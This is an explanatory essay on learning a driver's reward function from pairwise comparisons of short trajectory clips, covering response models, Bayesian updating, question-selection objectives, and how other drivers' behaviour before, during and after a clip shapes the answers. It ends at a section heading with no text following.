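# Learning preferences from pairwise trajectory comparisons when other agents are present

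## What is learned when a person compares two trajectories?

Preference-based reward learning is a family of methods for inferring how a person wants a machine to behave. The person watches two short examples of behaviour, usually video clips, and picks the better one. A computer fits a scoring rule to a number of these choices as closely as it can, and the machine then plans its behaviour to score highly under that rule. Researchers have used this approach on robot arms, exoskeletons and simulated cars. The choices are harder to interpret when the machine shares its surroundings with people or machines that act for themselves, as a car does in traffic.

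A person is riding in a car on a motorway when a driver in the next lane starts to merge in front of her. The other driver may do this politely, signalling and waiting for room, or may cut in. The person then sees two clips that continue the scene from the same instant. In one, her car yields and lets the other driver into the lane, and in the other it closes the gap. Suppose she picks the clip where her car yields.

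Explaining what that answer reveals requires a few definitions. The *ego car* is the car whose behaviour should match her preferences. The *other agents* are the cars, people or robots that act in the same scene and that the learner does not control. A *trajectory* is the sequence of states and actions of the ego car and the other agents over a short period. It includes each car's position and speed at every time step and what each driver does next, so the merging car's movements are part of it too. A *feature* is a number computed from a trajectory, such as the average speed or the smallest distance to another car, and a *reward function* is a rule that turns the features into a single score. Most work in this area uses a weighted sum, which Biyik, Anari and Sadigh (2024), in *Batch Active Learning of Reward Functions from Human Preferences*, write as R(ξ) = w·φ(ξ), where ξ is the trajectory,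 φ(ξ) the list of its features and w the list of weights. The designer chooses the features in advance, and the computer has to learn the weights.

Some invented numbers show what one answer does to the weights. Let the yielding clip have an average speed of 26 metres per second and a smallest clearance of 20 metres, and let the other clip have 28 metres per second and 8 metres. By yielding, the ego car loses 2 metres per second and gains 12 metres of clearance. If the person picks the clip with the higher score, then 12 times her weight on clearance must exceed 2 times her weight on speed, so six extra metres of clearance are worth more to her than one extra metre per second. That is all the answer establishes. It rules out some exchange rates between speed and clearance and leaves the rest open. Any feature with the same value in both clips drops out of the subtraction, and since the two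 clips start from the same state, a good deal is the same in both. (People also answer inconsistently, so in practice a response model, which gives the probability of each answer, takes the place of the strict inequality.)

### Why ask for comparisons at all

Instead of comparing trajectories, a person could demonstrate what she wants and have the machine infer the reward, a technique called inverse reinforcement learning. But with many machines she cannot give a good demonstration. *Active Preference-Based Learning of Reward Functions* (Sadigh, Dragan and colleagues, 2017) gives as examples the motion of a robot arm with many joints and an aggressive driving manoeuvre. A person who could never steer such an arm through a good movement may still recognize one, and *A Bayesian Approach for Policy Learning from Trajectory Preference Queries*, by Wilson, Fern and Tadepalli, starts from this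 observation.

Asking a person to score a single clip works little better. Biyik and colleagues assume that people cannot reliably assign a value to a robot's trajectory, and it is hard to say what would make a lane change worth 7.3 rather than 6.8. A person can say which of two lane changes is better without using a numerical scale.

Most adults can drive, so for cars the case against demonstrations has to rest on something other than a lack of skill. Basu, Yang and colleagues (2018), in *Do You Want Your Autonomous Car To Drive Like You?*, put 15 students through two sessions in a driving simulator. In the first session, the students drove a 9.6-mile track with 14 driving tasks, including merging onto an expressway between two cars. In the second, they sat as passengers while simulated autonomous cars performed six of the tasks, grouped into four tests, in four styles: aggressive, defensive,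 another participant's and their own. The researchers didn't tell the students that their own driving was included. They also changed the scenery and smoothed the recorded driving, because people in a pilot had recognised themselves by their clumsy use of the simulator's brakes.

Overall, the students preferred a more defensive driving style than their own, and 9 of the 15 preferred a style other than their own on at least one test. On each test, 80 to 93% of them preferred the style they thought was closest to their own, but 46 to 67% were wrong about which style that was. A car that copied these students' driving would have given many of them a ride they did not want, and they would have thought it was not driving like them.

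The finding is suggestive but small, and the difference was significant on only two of the four tests. On one of the others, the average choice was more aggressive than the students' own driving, because several students had left more room than even the defensive car did. The students rated each style on a seven-point scale rather than choosing between pairs of clips, so the study is evidence against copying a person's driving, but it doesn't show that comparisons recover what the person wants.

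A system can also ask people about their preferences directly. *Personalized Autonomous Driving via Optimal Control* (2026) describes a system that collects the user's preferred clearance margin through a questionnaire and feeds the responses directly into the planner. This is surely quicker than inferring the preference from comparisons when a person can name the quantity she cares about. Comparisons are worth using when she cannot name it, or when she wants a trade-off among several quantities.

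A comparison provides little information, at most one bit per answer according to *Active Preference-Based Gaussian Process Regression for Reward Learning and Optimization* (Bıyık, Huynh and colleagues, 2023). An answer provides a full bit only if both options looked equally likely beforehand. If the computer already gave a 90% chance that the person would choose yielding, the expected information falls to about 0.47 bits, and inconsistent answers lower it further. This is tolerable when there are few features. Five weights, each placed on a ten-step scale, make 100,000 candidate reward functions, and 17 perfect answers could in principle single out one of them. Real answers are far from perfect, and richer models need many more of them. Bıyık and colleagues estimate that reward functions built from neural networks typically take tens of thousands of comparisons, which is more than any passenger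 will answer. Researchers in this field therefore put effort into choosing which pairs to show.

The person's answer also doesn't include her reason. She may have picked the clip in which the car yields because she feared a collision, because she thought the other driver had waited long enough, or because she was in no hurry that day. The computer receives the same bit in each case and can attribute the choice only to the features that the designer supplied.

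### From ranking policies to comparing drives

The idea predates its use for cars. Cheng, Fürnkranz and colleagues (2011) brought preferences into reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program improves its behaviour through trial and reward, in *Preference-Based Policy Iteration*. However, their preferences ranked actions within a given state. Wilson and colleagues also pointed out that the method relied on a known reward function and did not interact with an expert.

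Akrour, Schoenauer and Sebag (2012), in *APRIL*, used an expert's rankings of a robot's behaviours. Their motivation was swarm robotics, where an engineer may know what the whole swarm should do but not what reward to give each robot. The robot demonstrates a behaviour, and the expert judges whether it beats the best one so far. The robot then updates its estimate of the expert's ranking and selects a new behaviour to demonstrate. On two test problems, driving an underpowered car up a hill and a cancer-treatment simulation, a couple of dozen rankings were enough to learn a competent policy (a rule that maps each situation to an action).

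At about the same time, Wilson and colleagues shortened what the expert had to watch. They objected that the earlier approach needed demonstrations long enough to reveal a policy's overall pattern of behaviour, so they used pairs of short runs from a common starting state instead. The runs lasted ten time steps in most of their experiments and a few seconds of riding in a simulated bicycle task. The two motorway clips follow the same format. However, the expert in the experiments was a program with a built-in target policy, and the learner inferred that policy rather than a reward.

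In 2017, Sadigh and colleagues extended the method to traffic. They learned a reward function from comparisons between continuous trajectories in scenes with other moving agents, and tested the method in simulated driving and then with real people. Learning a reward is useful because a planner can use the weights to compute what to do in a scene the person never saw.

The learned weights transfer to new scenes only if the same reward holds in every scene, whatever the other agents are doing or did a minute ago. The ego car can still behave differently from scene to scene. With a single set of weights, it can yield to a fast car close alongside and narrow the gap to a slow one further back, because the speeds and distances differ and so do the scores. But the trade-off between clearance and speed must stay the same, meaning the number of metres of clearance the person would give up for a given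 increase in speed.

In 2019, Basu, Bıyık and colleagues challenged this assumption in *Active Learning of Reward Dynamics from Hierarchical Queries*. In their central example, another driver merges aggressively, and the user picks the clip in which the ego car slows down. Having to slow down annoys her, and when a similar scene comes up in a later question, she picks the clip in which the ego car keeps the other driver out. A method that fits one set of weights has to treat part of this pattern as noise. Basu and colleagues argue instead that both answers were accurate and that the user had switched *mode* between them. A mode is a temporary state, such as calm or competitive, with its own reward weights. They proposed learning both the weights of every mode and whatever governs the switches, which together they call reward dynamics.

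The motorway story is plausible but hypothetical, and when the same researchers tested their method on ten people, they found no significant dependence on modes. The earlier simulator study offers some indirect support. The gap between the students' own driving style and their preferred one varied significantly from test to test, and Basu and colleagues concluded that preferences depend on context. But those tests used different manoeuvres, a lane change in one and a turn at a junction in another. They did not compare the same manoeuvre after rude and after courteous driving by someone else, as the motorway case requires.

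### What "preference" refers to

Part of the disagreement is about the word "preference". If another driver cuts in and, half a minute later, a person picks the clip in which her car closes the gap, she has made a *momentary choice*. A comparison records only this choice, which is a fact about one person at one time.

A *stable ranking* is an ordering of trajectories that a person would reproduce next week, in a different mood and after different traffic. A fixed reward function models a stable ranking, so every method that fits one infers such a ranking from the person's choices. This inference is safe only if her choices do not depend on something that varied between the questions and that the features leave out. A person with a stable ranking can still give unstable answers. For example, if she always prefers closing the gap after a cut-in and yielding after a polite merge, her ranking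 is steady over clips that include the merge but looks erratic over clips that begin after it.

What she *endorses on reflection* may differ from both. She might close the gap every time another driver cuts in, yet say later, when asked, that her car should let such drivers in. More comparisons of the same sort will not settle whether the car should follow her habit or her considered view, because they only measure the habit more precisely.

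Science in the Classroom's *Driving on autopilot* presents six online studies in which participants approved of autonomous cars that would sacrifice their passengers for the greater good, and hoped that other people would buy them. For themselves, they preferred cars that protect passengers at all costs. These are survey answers, and fatal dilemmas are very different from lane changes. Still, the same people gave opposing answers depending on whether they were asked which cars are good to have on the road or which car they would like to ride in. Basu and colleagues used the second kind of question when they had their ten participants rate the trajectories their method produced, with the statement "I would like to ride this car."

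## How do the answers become a reward function, and which questions are asked?

Learning a fixed reward function R(ξ) = w·φ(ξ) means finding the weights w. The standard methods treat each answer as evidence that makes some weights more probable and others less. If they instead assumed that people always pick the clip with the higher score, a single mistaken answer could permanently rule out the true weights.

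### The probability of an answer

As their response model, most researchers in this field use the Bradley-Terry model, a standard statistical model of paired comparisons, in which only the difference between the two rewards matters. The probability of choosing clip A over clip B is

P(A | w) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(R(A) − R(B))))

which is the logistic function of the reward difference. When the rewards are equal, the person is as likely to choose one clip as the other. If A is ahead by 1, she chooses it 73% of the time, and if A is ahead by 4.4, 99% of the time. The model therefore predicts most mistakes on pairs of nearly equal clips.

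On the motorway, suppose the features are speed and clearance, each on a scale from 0 to 1. The clip in which the ego car yields has the features (0.4, 0.9), and the clip in which it closes the gap has (0.9, 0.4). A calm person might have the weights (1.0, 5.4), meaning she cares much more about clearance than speed. Yielding then scores 0.4 × 1.0 + 0.9 × 5.4 = 5.26, and closing the gap scores 3.06. The difference of 2.2 gives a 0.90 probability that she picks "yield". With competitive weights of (5.4, 1.0), the scores swap and that probability falls to 0.10.

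Because only differences in reward count, comparisons cannot determine its absolute level. Adding 100 to the score of every trajectory changes none of the probabilities. A planner that searches for the highest-scoring trajectory will still find the same one.

Doubling the calm weights to (2.0, 10.8) doesn't change the ranking of the trajectories, but it doubles the difference in reward to 4.4 and raises the probability of "yield" to 0.99. Larger weights therefore describe a person who answers more consistently. *Asking Easy Questions* (Bıyık, Palan and colleagues, 2019) mentions a temperature parameter β that multiplies every reward and sets how noisy the choices are. But the probabilities depend only on the product of β and w, so the researcher has to fix one of them by convention, often by capping the length of w at 1. At length 1 the calm weights become (0.18, 0.98), and β has to be about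 5.5 to give the original probability of 0.90. If the researcher fixes both, with β at 1 and the length of w capped at 1, no weights can make either answer to the motorway question more than 67% likely.

### From answers to a belief

Before the first question, the computer starts from a prior, which assigns a probability to every possible set of weights. After each answer, Bayes' rule multiplies the probability of each set by the chance that a person with those weights would have answered that way:

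P(w | answer) ∝ P(answer | w) × P(w)

The computer then rescales the results so they add up to 1. This distribution is the posterior, also called the current belief.

Suppose that only the calm and the competitive weights are possible, that each has a prior probability of 0.5, and that the person has one or the other for good. She picks "yield". The products are 0.90 × 0.5 = 0.45 for the calm weights and 0.10 × 0.5 = 0.05 for the competitive ones, so the belief in the calm weights rises to 0.45/0.50 = 0.90. A second "yield" takes it to 0.99. If she answers "close the gap" the second time, the belief returns to 0.50, as though she had never answered. (The model puts the contradiction down to noise, although it could also be a sign that her preferences shifted.)

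The order of the answers makes no difference, because the final belief is the prior multiplied by the probabilities of all the answers. Multiplying the probabilities assumes that each answer depends only on the current question and the weights, not on what the person saw or chose earlier. *Learning Reward Functions from Diverse Sources of Human Feedback* (Bıyık, Losey and colleagues, 2020) states this assumption explicitly.

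In practice the weights can take any value, and repeating the same question can't determine them. The two motorway clips differ by 0.5 on each feature, so the answer depends only on how far the clearance weight exceeds the speed weight. A person with the weights (3.0, 7.4) would answer just as the calm person does, even though speed matters about twice as much to her relative to clearance. To distinguish them, the computer has to ask about a different trade-off, such as a pair in which one clip is faster by 0.8 and has 0.2 less clearance. The calm person would pick the faster clip 43% of the time and the other person 72% of the time.

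Continuous weights also complicate the rescaling, which now requires an integral over all possible weights with no simple formula. Bıyık and colleagues avoid computing it by drawing samples from the belief with the Metropolis-Hastings algorithm. The algorithm starts at some set of weights and proposes a small random change. If the new weights are more probable given the prior and the answers, it moves there. If they are only a third as probable, it moves with a probability of one third and otherwise stays. This rule uses only the ratio of the two probabilities, so the unknown integral cancels out. After many steps, the algorithm has visited each region of weights roughly in proportion to its probability, so a sample of the visited weights can approximate the whole distribution.

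Sadigh (2017), in *Safe and Interactive Autonomy*, describes the belief as log-concave, so it has no separate peaks for the algorithm to miss.

### Choosing the next pair

A question is useful if its answer is likely to change the belief a lot. Planning the best sequence of questions in advance, with each question depending on the earlier answers, is computationally intractable in general. Researchers therefore choose questions greedily. They pick the best single question, update the belief with the answer, and repeat.

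In 2017, Sadigh and colleagues chose questions by *volume removal*. Take the current belief, multiply each set of weights by the probability of the answer, and skip the rescaling. The total is now less than 1, and the shortfall is the volume that the answer removed. The method looks for the pair of clips that maximises the expected shortfall,

E[1 − P(answer | w)]

where the average runs over the current belief and over the answers that the belief predicts. If p is the predicted probability that the person picks the first clip, the expression comes to 2p(1 − p), which is largest when p = 0.5.

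The program built both clips itself by searching over continuous trajectories that obeyed the car's dynamics, instead of picking clips from a ready-made list. In simulated driving, it converged on the desired reward faster than methods that did not choose their questions actively or did not build their own clips. Sadigh and colleagues also proved a bound on the number of questions it needed. In their test with real people, the reward functions learned from different participants were similar, so the study is weak evidence that the method can tell one person's preferences from another's.

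Two years later, Bıyık and colleagues proved that a pair of identical clips maximises the volume removal objective. Whatever a person's weights are, she picks each clip with probability 0.5, so p is 0.5 and the expected volume removed is as large as it can be. Yet the computer learns nothing about her weights from her answer. Volume removal does not distinguish between answers that are unpredictable because the computer does not know what she wants and answers that are unpredictable because she has nothing to choose between.

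Exact duplicates are easy to exclude, but near-duplicates cause the same problem. Bıyık and colleagues give the example of a car learning how fast to merge, when any speed from 20 to 30 miles per hour is equally likely to be right. Splitting the range in half means asking a passenger to choose between merging at 24.9 and 25.1 miles per hour, which no passenger could do reliably.

Volume removal still worked in earlier experiments. The 2019 explanation is that the search rarely finds the true maximum and settles on some other pair that happens to be informative. The flaw also depends on the exact response model. Palan, Landolfi and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Reward Functions by Integrating Human Demonstrations and Preferences*, attribute to the 2017 work an approximation that replaces the logistic formula with min(1, exp(R(A) − R(B))). For identical clips, this expression equals 1 for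 both answers, so neither answer removes any volume and the pair becomes the worst choice instead of the best. The proof of the flaw assumes that the two answers' probabilities add up to 1, which is true in the Bradley-Terry model but not in the approximation.

Bıyık and colleagues proposed choosing questions by *information gain*, the expected reduction in uncertainty about the weights:

I = H(answer) − E[H(answer | w)]

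H is entropy, which measures uncertainty in bits. It is 1 bit when two answers are equally likely, 0.47 bits when the odds are 90 to 10, and 0 when the answer is certain. The first term is the computer's uncertainty about the person's answer. The second is the uncertainty that would remain if her weights were known, so it measures how unsure she would be herself. A pair scores high if the computer cannot predict the answer but the person can give it easily.

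The table applies both objectives to three pairs, starting from equal belief in the calm and the competitive weights.

| Pair of clips | Calm person picks first clip | Competitive person picks first clip | Expected volume removed | Information gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two identical clips | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 bits |
| Yield, or close the gap | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.53 bits |
| A pair that splits the two cleanly | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.50 | 1 bit |

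Volume removal cannot separate the three pairs, while information gain puts them in the right order. It costs about the same to compute.

Information gain also provides a rule for when to stop. If every question imposes a burden, such as taking the person's time, Bıyık and colleagues show that the computer should stop as soon as no remaining question's information gain outweighs its burden. After one answer, asking the motorway question again would bring only 0.21 bits. If that were the only question available and the burden of asking it were equivalent to 0.3 bits each time, the computer should ask it once and stop.

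The 2019 paper also claimed that choosing questions greedily by information gain is guaranteed to come close to the best possible sequence. In the 2020 paper, Bıyık and colleagues say there is no such guarantee, because the diminishing returns it requires can fail when each question depends on earlier answers. Volume removal does have a guarantee, but only about the volume removed, which can have little to do with learning, as the identical clips show.

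### How close are the learned weights?

To compare methods, researchers usually replace the person with a simulated user whose true weights, w*, they have chosen themselves. They then measure progress with the alignment metric, which comes from the 2017 driving work. They draw samples of w from the belief, compute the cosine of the angle between each sample and the true weights, and take the average:

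m = average of (w*·w) / (‖w*‖ ‖w‖)

A value of 1 means that every sample points in the true direction. The cosine doesn't depend on the length of w, which is sensible because a planner's choice of trajectory doesn't either. The cosine between the calm and competitive weights is 0.36. If the person is calm and the belief in the calm weights is 0.90, the alignment is 0.90 × 1 + 0.10 × 0.36, or about 0.94.

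High alignment doesn't guarantee the right behaviour. If the true weights are (1.0, 1.1) and the learned weights are (1.1, 1.0), their cosine is above 0.99, but a planner choosing between the two motorway clips would yield under the true weights and close the gap under the learned ones. The weights (0, 1) and (0.6, 1) have a cosine of only 0.86, but the planner would yield under either.

In the first of these cases the person loses little, since the rewards of the two clips differ by only 0.05 under her true weights. In general, the reward she loses is at most the distance between the true and learned weights multiplied by the distance between the features of the trajectory she wanted and those of the one she got. A small error in the weights therefore loses her little reward in a familiar scene, where the features stay within a narrow range, but can lose her much more in a new scene where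 they vary more widely.

The metric also depends on the units. Measuring clearance in centimetres instead of metres would divide its weight by 100 and change the cosines without changing the car's behaviour. Bıyık and colleagues scaled their features to have equal variance when the simulated machine acts at random. This convention is reasonable, but another would produce different alignment scores.

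### Do easier questions help?

In their 2019 experiments, Bıyık and colleagues compared the two objectives on four simulated tasks: an abstract dynamical system, driving on a road with another car, tossing an object into baskets, and reaching with a robot arm among obstacles. The features in the driving task were the car's distance from the centre of its lane, its speed, its heading and its smallest distance to another vehicle. They drew 100 sets of true weights at random, and for each question the program searched 500,000 randomly generated pairs.

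Information gain raised the alignment faster on all four tasks. The simulated users also gave fewer wrong answers with it than with volume removal, especially to the early questions. But it reduced wrong answers only slightly compared with pairs chosen at random, so its advantage over random questions must come mainly from how much each answer reveals.

Some of the simulated users could also answer "About Equal", which adds a parameter to the response model for the smallest difference a person can perceive. With the value used in the experiments, the calm person on the motorway would say "yield" 77% of the time, "about equal" 19% and "close the gap" 4%. This option helped volume removal considerably, because identical clips no longer maximise its objective, but information gain still learned faster.

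The simulated users answered according to the same response model that the learner assumed, so these simulations show what happens when that model is correct. To test the methods with people, Bıyık and colleagues recruited 15 participants for the driving and tossing simulations and 12 for a physical robot arm. Each participant answered 30 questions per task, 15 from each method in random order, without knowing which method had produced each question. After every question, they rated the statement "It was easy to choose between the trajectories that the robot showed me."

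Participants found the information-gain questions easier on all three tasks. In driving and tossing, they also reported significantly fewer pairs that they could not tell apart. After those two tasks, they saw one trajectory planned with each set of learned weights and, on average, preferred the one planned with the information-gain weights.

This is decent evidence that the questions were easier, and somewhat weaker evidence that the learned rewards were better, because it comes from 15 people judging one pair of trajectories per task. It provides little evidence about whether people have stable preferences, because the researchers asked participants to rank the features before the questions began, to encourage consistent answers. That is a sensible way to compare two methods of choosing questions, but it also nudges people towards behaving as if they had one fixed reward.

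### Adding a demonstration

Comparisons narrow down the reward weights slowly at first, when almost any weights are still possible. Palan and colleagues proposed starting with a demonstration. Their method treats a demonstrated trajectory as more probable the higher its reward, with a temperature parameter that controls how much to trust the demonstration. The resulting distribution over weights becomes the prior for the comparisons. A rough demonstration can narrow the search to a region of plausible weights, and comparisons can then refine the estimate within it.

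On the simulated driving task, one demonstration plus 10 comparisons reached the same alignment as 30 comparisons alone. Matching that combination with comparisons alone took 35 on a spacecraft-landing task and 20 with a robot arm. Each condition ran eight times with a simulated user. Three demonstrations were better than one for the spacecraft, but in driving the benefit disappeared after about 10 comparisons, and with the robot arm three were worse than one. Palan and colleagues attribute the robot arm result to poorer demonstrations, which concentrated the prior in the wrong place.

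The driving result probably overstates the value of demonstrations. A planner produced them by maximising the simulated user's true reward, so they showed what the user wanted. The students in the earlier simulator study, however, mostly wanted to be driven more defensively than they drove themselves. A prior built from their own driving would have started out too aggressive, and some of the comparisons would have been spent correcting it.

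Any demonstrations should be collected before the comparisons. Bıyık and colleagues prove that this order yields at least as much information as the reverse when the computer chooses questions by information gain. A demonstration is equally informative at any point, but if it comes first, the computer can use it to choose better questions.

Palan and colleagues also had 15 people train a physical robot arm to reach a goal while avoiding an obstacle and staying low. Each person trained it once with five demonstrations and once with one demonstration and 15 comparisons. They judged the arm trained with comparisons better at the task and said they would rather use that system again (p = 0.02 for both). They did not find it easier to use, and several complained about waiting about 45 seconds for the computer to generate each question.

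The robots trained only on demonstrations did surprisingly badly, and in many cases the arm did not even reach for the goal. The learned reward function gave too much weight to avoiding the obstacle. In one test scene the obstacle stood closer to the robot than it had during training, and the penalty for going near it was larger than the reward for reaching the goal.

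## What does a short comparison leave out about the other agents?

The two motorway clips start at the same instant, last a few seconds, and show one version of what the other driver does. A person's choice between them may also depend on what the other driver did earlier, how that driver would have responded if her car had moved differently, and what she expects to happen after the clips end. The reward R(ξ) can account for these only if the clip's features reflect them.

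### Before the clip

Suppose both clips in a comparison begin with the other car halfway across the lane marking, just ahead of the ego car. Its driver may have signalled for five seconds and moved over once there was room, or may have swerved across a second ago. In their 2019 work on reward dynamics, Basu and colleagues define the scene's state by the cars' positions and velocities, which can be the same at that instant in both cases. The same two clips can therefore follow either manoeuvre, and a fixed reward computed from them predicts the same answer after a polite merge as after a cut-in, whatever its weights.

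If the person never saw how the merge started, she has to guess, and her answer partly reflects that guess. If she did see it, her answer may be well informed, but the computer has stored only the two clips and her choice. The computer's missing history is easier to fix, because it only has to record the earlier seconds and use them.

An earlier question can also unintentionally influence how the user answers a later one, as when her annoyance carries over in the 2019 example. One remedy is to show her a context clip first, so that the computer has a record of what she has just experienced.

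### During the clip

In several driving studies, the other car follows a stored path. In *Learning from Richer Human Guidance* (Basu, Singhal and Dragan, 2018), each question consists of an initial state, one trajectory for the other car and two trajectories for the user's car, so only the user's car behaves differently between the two clips. The researchers generated a pool of 7,000 questions from 40 environments and 19 plausible reward functions.

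Bıyık and Sadigh (2018), in *Batch Active Preference-Based Learning of Reward Functions*, treat the other agents' actions as something the program could choose, but both clips in a comparison share them. In their experiments, they fixed these actions to make the trajectories more realistic. They sampled 500,000 pairs of trajectories, and another car with randomly sampled controls would presumably have swerved erratically.

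A shared path has the advantage that the two clips differ only because of what the ego car does, but it hides how the other car would react to the ego car. Suppose the person dislikes forcing other drivers to brake, and the designer has included a feature for it. On a stored path, the other car brakes the same way in both clips, so the feature drops out of R(A) − R(B). Her answers to such questions therefore provide no direct evidence about the feature's weight, however many she gives.

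The other driver's reaction can reverse what the car should do. Suppose a person has the competitive weights, (5.4, 1.0), and a weight of −3 on the other driver's braking, measured from 0 to 1. When the other car follows a stored path without braking, she picks closing the gap 90% of the time, as before. If the other driver brakes as hard as possible and the other features stay the same, the score for closing the gap falls from 5.26 to 2.26, below the 3.06 for yielding, and she picks it only 31% of the time. A car trained only on stored paths would still close the gap when she would prefer it to yield.

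Asking for her reasons may not help. In the 2018 study, Basu and colleagues also asked users which feature was most responsible for each choice. Ten people answered 20 of these questions and 20 plain comparisons. When they later compared the resulting trajectories side by side, they preferred the ones learned from the richer questions 74% of the time. But only one of the seven features on the list, the distance to other cars, concerned the traffic, so a person who yielded to spare the other driver from braking had no way to say so.

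The alternative is a reactive agent, a simulated driver that responds to the ego car. When the ego car closes the gap, this driver may brake, and the person can show whether she minds. But somebody has to decide how the simulated driver responds. In the example above, her chance of closing the gap is 90% with a driver who holds course and 31% with one who brakes. If the features record the braking, the computer can allow for the difference. If they don't, it will wrongly attribute an effect of the driver model to her preferences. Sadigh and colleagues warned in 2017 that a learned reward depends strongly on the environments and trajectories used in training. With reactive agents, the driver model becomes part of that training.

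Reactive agents also make questions slower to generate, since the program has to simulate the other driver's response to every candidate trajectory. A faster compromise would be to store two paths for the other car, one for each clip. But somebody would still have to decide which response goes with which move, and those choices amount to a very small driver model.

### After the clip

People may also judge a clip by what seems likely to happen next. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2022) compares two clips of a car near a brick wall. In the first, the car is moving fast towards the wall, and the clip ends just before the crash. In the second, the car avoids an imminent crash but scrapes the wall. If the reward penalises bumping into the wall, the first clip scores higher because the car hasn't hit it yet, but most people would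 surely prefer the second.

Knox and colleagues call the usual assumption *partial return*: the person compares the total reward collected within each clip. The reward R(ξ) works this way, since it depends only on what the clip contains. They propose *regret* instead, which measures how far a clip falls short of the best available behaviour. When actions have predictable results, it is

regret(ξ) = V\*(start) − [R(ξ) + V\*(end)]

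where V\* is the total reward obtainable from a state onwards by acting as well as possible. A clip in which every action is optimal has a regret of zero. The probability of choosing A over B is the logistic function of regret(B) − regret(A). If both clips start from the same state, V\*(start) cancels out, and what remains is the reward within each clip plus the value of the state in which it ends.

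Suppose a clip stops just as the ego car closes the gap, with the other car still edging over. For a person with the competitive weights and no concern about braking, partial return again predicts a 90% chance that she chooses to close the gap. Suppose also that the drive after yielding is worth 5. The drive after closing the gap is worth 5 if the other driver brakes, but nothing if the other driver keeps coming and her car has to brake hard. If she is sure the other driver will brake, both clips gain 5, so the chance stays at 90%. If she is sure the other driver will not brake, closing the gap totals 5.26 and yielding totals 8.06, so she chooses to close the gap only 6% of the time. The two options are equal for her when she thinks the other driver has a 56% chance of braking.

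Events before the clip can therefore change her answer without changing what she wants. She might think a polite driver has a 90% chance of braking and a driver who has just cut in has a 20% chance. With the same weights, her probability of closing the gap would drop from 85% after a polite merge to 14% after a cut-in. In the 2019 example, being cut off makes the user more competitive, which would raise that probability, and a comparison records only the net result of the two effects.

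Another driver's response is uncertain, and Knox and colleagues use a more general formula for such cases. It compares the best expected reward from each state with the expected reward of the action taken, so it measures the quality of the decision rather than the outcome. Closing the gap then has the same regret whether the other driver brakes or hits the ego car. Applying this formula to a passenger's preferences makes the strong assumption that the passenger also judges decisions regardless of how they turn out. Knox and colleagues suspect that people can judge by either decisions or outcomes, and that training or question design can influence which they do.

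The two accounts were tested on people, although not in traffic. Workers recruited online learned a game in which a delivery van crosses a 10-by-10 grid, earning money at its destination and losing it for hitting a sheep. The workers then compared pairs of short routes. On 1,812 answers from 50 people, the average prediction loss was 0.57 for the regret model, 0.62 for partial return and 0.69 for guessing. This means the regret model typically gave the person's actual answer a probability of about 57%, compared with 54% for partial return and 50% for guessing.

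That is a modest advantage, but the researchers also found that the values of the start and end states influenced people's choices independently of partial return, so people did look beyond the end of the clip. However, the van was the only thing that moved, and the researchers had taught participants the rules and rewards beforehand. On a motorway, a person has to predict what another driver will do, and may be wrong.

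The regret model assumes that the person correctly predicts what will follow each clip. In *Choice Between Partial Trajectories*, Marklund and Van Roy (2024) propose a score called the *bootstrapped return*, R(ξ) + V(end), which adds the reward within the clip to the person's own estimate of what will follow. Suppose she wrongly believes that the simulated driver will brake, and picks the clip that closes the gap. A computer that knows the driver will not brake, and assumes she knows it too, may conclude that she hardly minds a near-collision. The bootstrapped model can instead attribute the choice to her optimism about what happens after the clip ends.

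Marklund and Van Roy prove that if a reward and a value function together reproduce a person's choices, the reward ranks long-run outcomes as she does, even if her beliefs are mistaken. The proof assumes that she judges clips by how she imagines them continuing, and that she imagines the effects of any one clip eventually fading. It also assumes that the two functions reproduce her preferences between all possible clips, of every length and from every starting state, whereas a few dozen answers about a merge cover far fewer comparisons.

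If people judge by regret but the computer assumes they judge by partial return, it treats a measure of how far each action falls short of the best one as a reward. *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (2023) examines this error. An early sign that people look ahead came from the 2017 work by Christiano and colleagues that popularised partial return. Marklund and Van Roy point out that the reward functions learned there expressed anticipated rewards. In traffic, such a reward would include a forecast of what other drivers will do. If the person expected them to brake, the learned weights would favour closing the gap too much on a road where drivers don't brake.

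According to *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025), partial return is still popular because learning a reward function with it is simpler and much research already builds on it.

### How long should a clip be?

A longer clip can show how the merge began and how the other driver responded, which leaves the person less to guess. But she still gives only one answer, now about more driving. Suppose the motorway clips last four seconds and both features are averages over the clip. If the researcher extends both clips to 20 seconds and the added driving is the same in both, the difference in reward shrinks from 2.2 to 0.44. The calm person's probability of picking "yield" falls from 90% to 61%, and the information gain falls from 0.53 bits to about 0.03. Real people may be better than this at ignoring the uneventful part. If the added driving also differs, the computer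 cannot determine which part decided her answer.

Knox and colleagues prove that, for any clip length, there are tasks in which error-free answers based on partial return fit two reward functions that call for different behaviour. For example, suppose a person assigns a reward of −10 to one second of hard braking, and a gentler manoeuvre takes two seconds. With one-second clips, she prefers either second of the gentler manoeuvre to the hard braking, whether its reward is −4 or −6. But the whole manoeuvre totals −8 in the first case, which is better than braking hard, and −12 in the second, which is worse. If she sometimes made mistakes, their frequency would help distinguish the two cases, because she would make more of them when the difference in reward is smaller.

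Clips of equal length also can't show whether the person comparing them wants the merge to end quickly. Adding the same reward to every second doesn't change any of the predicted answers, but it could make a planner prolong the merge. It may be better to end each clip once the other driver has responded, rather than after a set time.

There is little direct evidence on clip length. In *Reinforcement Learning with Pairwise Preferences in Long-Term Decision Problems*, Colaço Carr, Panangaden and colleagues (2026) varied the number of time steps over which a learner averaged its preference signal, in simulated robot tasks of up to 2,048 steps. Performance fell in most of the tasks as that number grew. This supports the worry about assigning credit, but a formula generated the preferences, so the experiment doesn't show how well people judge longer clips.

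The same work contains a theoretical result that seems, at first, to make the other driver's past irrelevant. Colaço Carr and colleagues define preferences between pairs of moments, each consisting of a state and an action. The best policy is one that does at least as well as any rival when they compare the moments the two policies produce over the long run. They prove that a policy that looks only at the current state can be best, even against rivals that remember everything. (The proof covers finite problems in which every fixed policy eventually settles into one long-run pattern, wherever it starts.)

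However, the preferences in this theory can depend on the past only if the state records it. If the state holds only positions and speeds, closing the gap on a polite driver and closing it on one who has just cut in can be identical, so the theory doesn't allow a person to prefer one to the other. Adding the cut-in to the state allows that preference, and the theorem still applies. The car then doesn't need to remember the whole drive, but only if its designer knew which parts of the past would matter to the person.

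## What happens when one fixed reward is fitted to preferences that shift?

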